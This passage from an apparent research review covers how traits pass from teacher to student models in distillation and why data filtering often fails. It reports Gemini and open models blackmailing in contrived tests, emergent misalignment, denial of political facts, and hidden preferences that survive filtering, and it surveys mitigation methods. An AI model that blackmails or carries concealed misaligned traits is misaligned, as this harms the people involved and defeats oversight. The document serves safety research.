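$$(\delta\cdot\delta')\,(a\cdot a')$$

to their cross-kernel. The second factor is large if the prompts produce similar activations. The first is large if both outputs respond in similar ways to changes in what the layer computes. In a language model, one must add such products over positions in the text and over layers.

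The distance Li, Dai and colleagues measured is similar to the second factor, and it predicted the spread of misalignment reasonably well. Zhang and colleagues also found that the original model's activations on a test prompt could predict how well aligned its answer would be after fine-tuning. This is the best evidence that the cross-kernel is more than a redescription of emergent misalignment. However, distance did not predict how the answers would change when a prompt was reworded or had random tokens added. Li, Dai and colleagues predicted those changes better with a direction fitted to the fine-tuned models' answers, which requires training the models first.

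In *Teaching Claude Why*, the advice conversations worked better relative to their size than the test-like scenarios, even though the scenarios probably resembled the test more closely. Adding ethical reasons to the answers also made a large difference when the scenarios stayed similar. Similar activations can't explain these results, but shared computations could, because answers that explain a principle may depend on computations that the model also uses in other dilemmas.

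To test this, one could use the model's starting weights to calculate the cross-kernel between each of Kutasov and colleagues' training datasets and the answers in the broader audit. If the cross-kernel is larger for the advice data, the starting gradients would explain at least part of the difference. If not, the advice data may have worked by changing the model's features during training, which this calculation would miss.

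Even a successful prediction would not explain why two behaviours share gradients. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained two models on documents about different specifications of how they should behave, then gave both the same alignment fine-tuning. The models could then adopt different values from the same examples. To first order, the documents may have changed which other answers shift when a model trains on those examples. The cross-kernel could reveal that change, but explaining it would require examining which behaviours and reasons the documents had linked.

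## How much is copied in realistic distillation, and what stops it?

In most experiments so far, researchers gave the teacher one trait on purpose. A developer who distils a production model usually has a teacher with many unplanned traits. The developer collects the teacher's answers to ordinary questions, filters out the bad ones and trains the student on the rest.

A June 2026 study by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, on traits that persist even after the data for supervised fine-tuning is filtered, comes close to this situation. Google DeepMind had earlier found that Gemini models with only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning scored similarly to the finished models on tests of safety, alignment and cheating at coding tasks. Most such traits therefore seem to be in place before reinforcement learning begins, at least in Gemini.

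### Changing the teacher while keeping the prompts

The team studied three traits of Gemini models:

- Negative emotion: a tester keeps telling the model that it is wrong, and a second model rates the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10.
- Date confusion: the model doubts that the year is really 2026 when asked to summarize documents from that year.
- Blackmail: the model blackmails someone in a highly contrived test that gives it the opportunity.

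For comparison, they used Olmo 3, an open model that does not show these traits after its own fine-tuning. They paired 10,000 of Olmo's fine-tuning prompts with four sets of answers. One set was the original answers from Olmo's training data, written by the open models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote one of the other three. They then fine-tuned the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash on each set.

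Blackmail and date confusion appeared in the student that learned from Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers and largely disappeared in the student that learned from Olmo's data. The Kimi and GLM students' scores on these behaviors also roughly followed their teachers' scores. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team switched from Gemini's prompts to Olmo's, and the choice of teacher made little difference.

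The team had started with seven possible reasons why filtering fails. For blackmail and date confusion, the comparison bears on them as follows:

| Possible reason | Implication of the comparison |
|---|---|
| Mild examples of the trait slip past the filter | Still possible |
| Subliminal learning | Less likely, because teacher and student have different starting weights |
| The student learns that it is Gemini and adopts traits that its pretraining data associate with Gemini | Simple versions are unlikely, because the three traits behave differently |
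| The student adopts the overall character that best fits the remaining answers, including the trait | Still possible |
| The prompts leave the tested behaviour open, so the student falls back on its pretraining | Unlikely, because the answers alone changed the outcome |
| Certain prompts cause the trait whatever the answers | Unlikely, for the same reason |
| Pretraining fixes the trait whatever the fine-tuning data | Ruled out, because other teachers' answers removed it |

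The evidence against subliminal learning is weaker than the rest, because Tang and colleagues found some transfer between separately pretrained models. Google DeepMind also notes that students showed less date confusion than their teachers but more blackmail, which does not look like simple copying, though linear theory allows both outcomes. Still, subliminal learning is probably not the main explanation, because dispositions can transfer more easily through ordinary prose than through accidental connections between digits and dispositions.

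### Why replacing answers works when deleting them fails

The team next looked for the answers responsible. In 540 of the 10,000 prompts, the Gemini or Olmo answer involved role-play, and in 734 it mentioned a date. Training on Gemini's answers to the role-play prompts and Olmo's answers to the rest was enough to produce blackmail, and the reverse prevented it. Swapping the answers to the date prompts had the same effects on date confusion. Yet deleting either group from the Gemini data made almost no difference.

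Simple addition can produce this pattern. Suppose that Gemini's role-play answers push the student toward blackmail by one unit, and all its other answers together push by one unit more. Olmo's role-play answers push by one unit in the opposite direction, and its other answers have no effect. If the student blackmails whenever the total is at least 1, the outcomes are:

| Role-play answers from | Other answers from | Total push | Blackmail |
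|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Gemini | 2 | Yes |
| Deleted | Gemini | 1 | Yes |
| Olmo | Gemini | 0 | No |
| Gemini | Olmo | 1 | Yes |
| Olmo | Olmo | −1 | No |

Deleting answers fails because the remaining ones are sufficient, while replacing them also pushes the student the other way. The numbers are invented, but first-order effects and a threshold could explain the result without the student inferring a character from its data. Results from random mixtures of Gemini and Olmo answers fit this explanation fairly well. Date confusion rose smoothly with Gemini's share of the answers, while blackmail appeared with relatively few Gemini answers, as it would if the threshold were low.

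Blackmail also seems to have many sources. Using Gemini's answers on 89 prompts that drew a refusal, less than 1% of the data, increased it. Google DeepMind suggests that Gemini blackmails because it readily plays a role, and that the student acquires this readiness. If so, filtering the data for blackmail would target the wrong behaviour.

### The same contrast in open models

A replication with open models used 20,000 prompts with the same mix of subjects as Olmo's. For blackmail, the teacher was Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed in almost every trial, and the student was Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which did so in 4.7% of trials before training. Training on Gemma's answers raised the student's rate to 25.8%. Deleting the 844 role-play prompts left the rate almost unchanged at 26.2%, but keeping them and replacing Gemma's answers with those of a Qwen model that rarely blackmails cut it to 8.7%.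 Transfer also depended on the student, and a smaller Qwen student trained on Gemma's answers blackmailed in at most 1% of trials.

Negative emotion passed from Gemma 3 27B to a Qwen student even after a filter removed every answer with a detectable trace of it. Combining several filters roughly doubled the number of deleted answers, but the student's average negative-emotion score fell only from 0.68 to 0.63 on the ten-point scale. In a separate run, deleting every answer that mentioned Google or Gemma stopped the student from identifying itself as Gemma, but it still expressed just as much negative emotion. This is good evidence that the negative emotion doesn't result from the student identifying as Gemma.

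The most surprising case was political censorship. A Qwen teacher denied about 44% of the documented facts in a set of questions on topics sensitive in China. A Llama model denied about 1% of them before training on Qwen's answers and about 35% afterward, even though answers on such topics had been filtered out. The filter had found only four in 20,000. Other political content in the training data may account for some of the transfer. Adding 660 questions about China with honest answers from Gemma lowered Llama's denial rate to about 5%.

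Teacher and student came from different model families in all these tests, so the results do not depend on shared starting weights. The tests don't establish whether the students learned from mild examples or from a broader character in the prose.

### Traits that fine-tuning brings out

A trait that appears after distillation may not have come from the teacher. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned an intermediate version of Olmo 3 on about 25,000 examples. They studied seven behaviours, such as using bold type, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they ranked the examples by their likely contribution, deleted the top 10% or 25%, and retrained the model. As a control, they deleted the same number of examples at random.

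Targeted deletion clearly outperformed random deletion only for refusals. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", but deleting the top 10% of examples did not make the model use such wording less. Even removing all the bold formatting from the examples did not reduce the share of answers with bold type.

Ranking did work in a test with 6,000 harmful financial answers and 6,000 harmless conversations. Deleting the half that a judge model ranked highest reduced misalignment from 18.7% to zero, while random deletion reduced it only to 13.9%. The judge had identified 97% of the harmful answers.

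Rosser and Lee suggest that the intermediate Olmo model already had most of the behaviours as part of how it acts as an assistant. Training on coding problems alone brought out much of the same behaviour, except that refusals did not increase. When they started the untrained model's reasoning with "Okay", it moved closer to the fine-tuned model on most of the behaviours.

In such cases, the student copies little or nothing from whoever wrote the answers. Comparing several teachers on the same prompts, as Google DeepMind did, can show whether a trait was copied. If every teacher's answers produce the trait, fine-tuning is probably bringing out something the student already had. Blackmail and date confusion depended on which teacher wrote the answers, so the answers evidently mattered for those traits.

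### Abilities that a student leaves behind

Imitation can also fail to copy something that remains in the teacher's weights. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) studies unlearning, which is meant to remove an ability from a trained model. Common methods mostly hide the ability, and a little fine-tuning brings it back.

They first tested whether perfect outputs would solve the problem. They trained one small language model on English and Korean text, and another, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the oracle's probabilities on text in both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. Finally, they fine-tuned both models on Korean. The formerly bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the oracle. A randomly initialized student that had imitated the same oracle learned it about as slowly as the oracle.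 The results were similar when they tried to remove multiplication and division instead of Korean.

Directions that are invisible in the training data could explain this. Whatever had supported Korean in the formerly bilingual student could remain in those directions, and fine-tuning could quickly reuse it. The randomly initialized student had no remnants of Korean to reuse.

In practice there is no oracle, so Lee and colleagues suppressed the ability with three standard unlearning methods and trained randomly initialized students on the suppressed models' soft labels. These students relearned the ability much more slowly than their teachers. In some cases they were almost as slow as models that had never seen the relevant data, even though the students' training text included Korean or multiplication problems. Students were less resistant to relearning when unlearning had left more of the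 ability visible in their teachers. In the arithmetic experiment, the teacher from one method still solved 6.8% of the unwanted problems, while the teacher from another solved 1.3%, and the first teacher's student was less resistant.

To save computing power, the researchers also started students partway between the suppressed model and a random one:

$$\theta_{\text{start}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N$$

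Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its size, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old weights to discard. Raising $\alpha$ increased both resistance to relearning and the training needed to restore the wanted abilities. At the strongest settings, the method matched the resistance of a model retrained without the unwanted data, using 60% to 80% of the computation. In a test with Gemma 2 2B on knowledge relevant to biological and cyber weapons, it slowed relearning but lowered scores on a general knowledge test by an average of 4.88 points. Lee and colleagues attribute that drop to training on too little text.

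This experiment varies how much of the teacher's weights the student shares, but it isn't a clean test of subliminal learning, because a student that starts with part of the teacher's weights may already have part of the ability, whatever it learns from the outputs. The students with random weights are more relevant. Their teachers still had the ability in a hidden form, and very little of it passed through the outputs. A suppressed preference might pass to the student more easily than Korean or multiplication, because a model needs to learn far less to acquire it.

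### Matching a teacher on the carrier task

Researchers knew before the work on subliminal learning that students often match their teachers poorly. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton and colleagues found large differences between the predictions of teacher and student, even when the student had the capacity to match the teacher exactly. They traced much of the gap to how hard it is to optimize the student. They also found that a closer match did not always make the student more accurate.

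The bilingual model shows that even a nearly perfect match leaves open what else a student has in its weights. Liu and colleagues provide a newer measurement with Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. Each model wrote 40,000 number lists as an owl-loving teacher. Before training, each student selected the 10,000 lists from each teacher that the owl prompt had made most probable by the student's own reckoning. The table shows how often the trained students named the owl:

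| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama | 1.0% | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| Gemma | 2.1% | 0.8% | 29.3% |

Students trained on lists from a different model acquired little or none of the preference, although they correctly predicted 96% to 100% of the tokens in those lists. In most of these pairs, the selected lists had looked more promising at the start than lists from the student's own model. Several students began to move toward the trait but did not continue.

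The students presumably reached such high accuracy by memorizing many of the 10,000 lists, each of which they saw ten times. The lists are close to random, so no model could predict new ones that well. The accuracy is therefore not evidence that the students had learned the teachers' probabilities. Comparing teacher and student probabilities on new prompts would be a better test of how closely they match.

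### Interventions as tests of the theory

Interventions can test the theory more directly by changing one supposed step in the transfer and leaving the rest of training alone. Kitkana and Arora's gradient projection did this in the digit classifier, and rewording prompts and masking divergence tokens did it for number lists. Newer methods act on the language model's weights or outputs during or after training. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* tests liminal training, the early drift penalty already tried in the digit classifier. Liu and colleagues limit movement along a known trait direction. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) looks for an unknown trait in what several weight updates have in common.

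| Method | Effect on the trait | Task cost | What the developer needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early drift penalty (*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*) | Average rise in the animal's probability falls from 3.3 to 0.9 points | Average gain on mathematics problems falls from 23.0 to 22.2 points | A starting model without the trait |
| Limit on a trait direction (Liu and colleagues) | In Qwen, owl answers fall from 30.7% to 1.7% and malicious ones from 29.5% to 6.4% | For animal preferences, about 0.1 points in Qwen and 4 in Llama, measured on the training lists | Knowledge of the trait, with prompts and answers that express it |
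| Removal of a shared direction (Egan and colleagues) | Preference falls to about the untrained model's level | Little or none at the right strength | Several varied datasets from one teacher, then a test for the trait to set the strength |

The percentages are not comparable between rows, because the studies used different models, traits and measurements.

### Penalizing early drift

In the language-model experiments, the penalty stayed at full strength for the first of three epochs and then fell steadily to zero. The figures in the table are averages across students of five models, trained on their teachers' step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems. Results differed widely between some models. In Gemma 3 4B, the penalty reduced the rise in the animal's probability from 13.3 to 4.1 points with no loss on mathematics, while Llama 3 8B lost 7.3 points on mathematics.

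These trait figures are averages over checkpoints throughout training, including the period when the penalty was strongest, so a penalty that only delayed the trait would also lower them. In the digit classifier, liminal training did little more than delay the trait, as linear theory predicts.

An experiment with a French-speaking teacher is harder to explain as a delay. The teacher solved English mathematics problems in French, and the researchers then asked the student general questions in English:

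| Training | French answers, average over training | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5% | 29.3% |
| No penalty | 74.6% | 59.1% |
| Penalty that fades after the first epoch | 5.5% | 51.8% |
| Penalty in the first epoch only | 7.3% | 56.4% |
| Penalty in the last epoch only | 39.1% | 42.0% |
| Constant penalty | 4.3% | 38.2% |

Without a penalty, the share of French answers passed 90% within 100 steps. With the reported settings, an epoch lasts 64 steps, so a student penalized only in the first epoch had another 128 steps to catch up, but it hardly did. This suggests that early training can determine where a student ends up, which is impossible in the linear model. The result is puzzling because the training answers were themselves in French, and the paper does not identify the mechanism. The experiment also tests ordinary imitation, so it shows what the penalty can suppress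 but not how subliminal learning works.

Fine-tuning on outputs from a teacher with no special preference also shifted the animals' probabilities, with larger shifts for animals the model already favoured. Changes of a fraction of a point are therefore hard to interpret without a control. The researchers could not reliably induce misalignment through subliminal learning in these models, so they could not test whether the penalty prevents it.

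### Holding a known trait still

Liu and colleagues measure a trait through a fixed set of questions and possible answers. They first record how system prompts with and without the trait change the starting model's log-probabilities for those answers. From this they calculate fixed weights $w$ that combine the log-probabilities $\ell$ into one trait score, whose change during training is

$$\delta=w\cdot(\ell_{\text{student}}-\ell_{\text{start}})$$

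The loss includes a penalty that is zero while $\delta$ stays within a narrow band around zero, and that grows with the square of how far $\delta$ is outside it. When the teacher had two traits, limiting both scores at once cut owl answers from 21.3% to 1.7% and malicious answers from 43.1% to zero.

The first-order rule predicts that this can work as efficiently as gradient projection did in the digit classifier. A second method tests that prediction more directly. Before each update, it predicts the trait score from the gradient, then makes the smallest correction that keeps the predicted score within the band. It reduced transfer in all four model-animal combinations where ordinary training had clearly produced it. In Qwen, owl answers fell from 15.4% to 0.3% and whale answers from 26.6% to almost zero. This extends Kitkana and Arora's result to language models, but the method also measures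 the actual score during training, so it can correct for some of the curvature that a first-order prediction misses.

The success is weaker evidence for one specific owl direction. Limiting a trait score built from shuffled animal labels still reduced owl answers from 15.4% to 2.6%, compared with 2.0% for the correct score. Limiting a random direction orthogonal to the owl direction left them at 13.0%. Holding the model's answers about animals roughly in place may therefore be enough. The method also trains on questions similar to the final test, so the owl preference might survive in other settings, such as when the model chooses characters for a story.

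The comparison is also weak on task accuracy. Liu and colleagues report that a constant KL penalty matched their method on malicious answers only by lowering accuracy about 12 points. But this accuracy was measured on the number lists used in training, so much of the loss may be poorer memorization of nearly random digits. The mathematics problems in the liminal training experiments are a better measure of what a developer would lose.

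The researchers also deliberately strengthened transfer. After each epoch, they replaced 3,000 of the 10,000 lists, either at random or with unused lists that the owl prompt made most probable for the current student. A Qwen student named the owl in 1.7% of its answers with random replacement and in 96.1% with the selected lists. When the teacher was a different model, selection added at most a few percentage points. This supports the idea that small effects from the lists accumulate when the lists keep matching the student's current state, and that they match much better when teacher and student are copies of one model.

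### Finding an unknown trait

A developer can't limit a trait that nobody has thought of. Egan and colleagues reason that a teacher's trait should affect all its students similarly, while each task requires different abilities. They fine-tune copies of one base model on several datasets from the same teacher and record the weight changes $\Delta_1,\dots,\Delta_m$. They then calculate

$$\hat u\propto S^{-1}\bar\Delta$$

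where $\bar\Delta$ is the average change and $S$ is the covariance matrix of the changes across datasets. Multiplying by $S^{-1}$ shrinks directions in which the datasets disagree.

Suppose three datasets move the trait by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 and an ability by 2, 6 and 10. The average change is 1 for the trait and 6 for the ability, so it points mostly toward the ability. The changes in the trait and the ability are uncorrelated, with variances of 0.02 and 10.7. Dividing each average by its variance gives 50 for the trait and 0.56 for the ability, so the new direction points almost entirely toward the trait.

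Egan and colleagues prove that $\hat u$ approaches the trait direction if two conditions hold. The trait must vary much less across datasets, relative to its average, than any shared ability does, and its strength must be uncorrelated with how much each dataset uses those abilities. They motivate the first condition with the one-step theorem, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it, because each dataset has its own Fisher matrix $F_j$ and the first steps $\eta F_jD$ could still point in very different directions.

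The experiments suggest that the steps have enough in common, at least for animal preferences in Qwen2.5-7B. The ten carrier tasks included lists of numbers, names and minerals, code, mathematics, and news summaries. For each task, the researchers calculated $\hat u$ from the other nine and removed that direction from the task's own weight change:

$$\theta(\alpha)=\theta_{\text{base}}+\Delta-\alpha(\Delta\cdot\hat u)\,\hat u$$

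In every reported case, some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 removed the preference while preserving task performance. Since the direction came from other tasks, it can't simply encode a quirk of the dataset under test.

Setting $\alpha=1$ removes the whole component along $\hat u$, and larger values move the weights in the opposite direction. In a linear model, the animal's name should become steadily rarer as $\alpha$ increases. Instead, it returned at values between about 1 and 5, and at higher values it appeared even in answers to unrelated questions. Egan and colleagues use this effect to identify the trait without knowing it in advance. The linear picture therefore fails for changes of this size, although small removals behave roughly as expected.

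The method returns a direction whether or not the teacher has an unwanted trait. A production teacher like Gemini also has a consistent tone, format and way of reasoning, which could affect every dataset as uniformly as a hidden preference does. The recovered direction might then mix these features with the trait. Applying the method to datasets from a neutral version of the same teacher would show how much of the direction comes from the trait.
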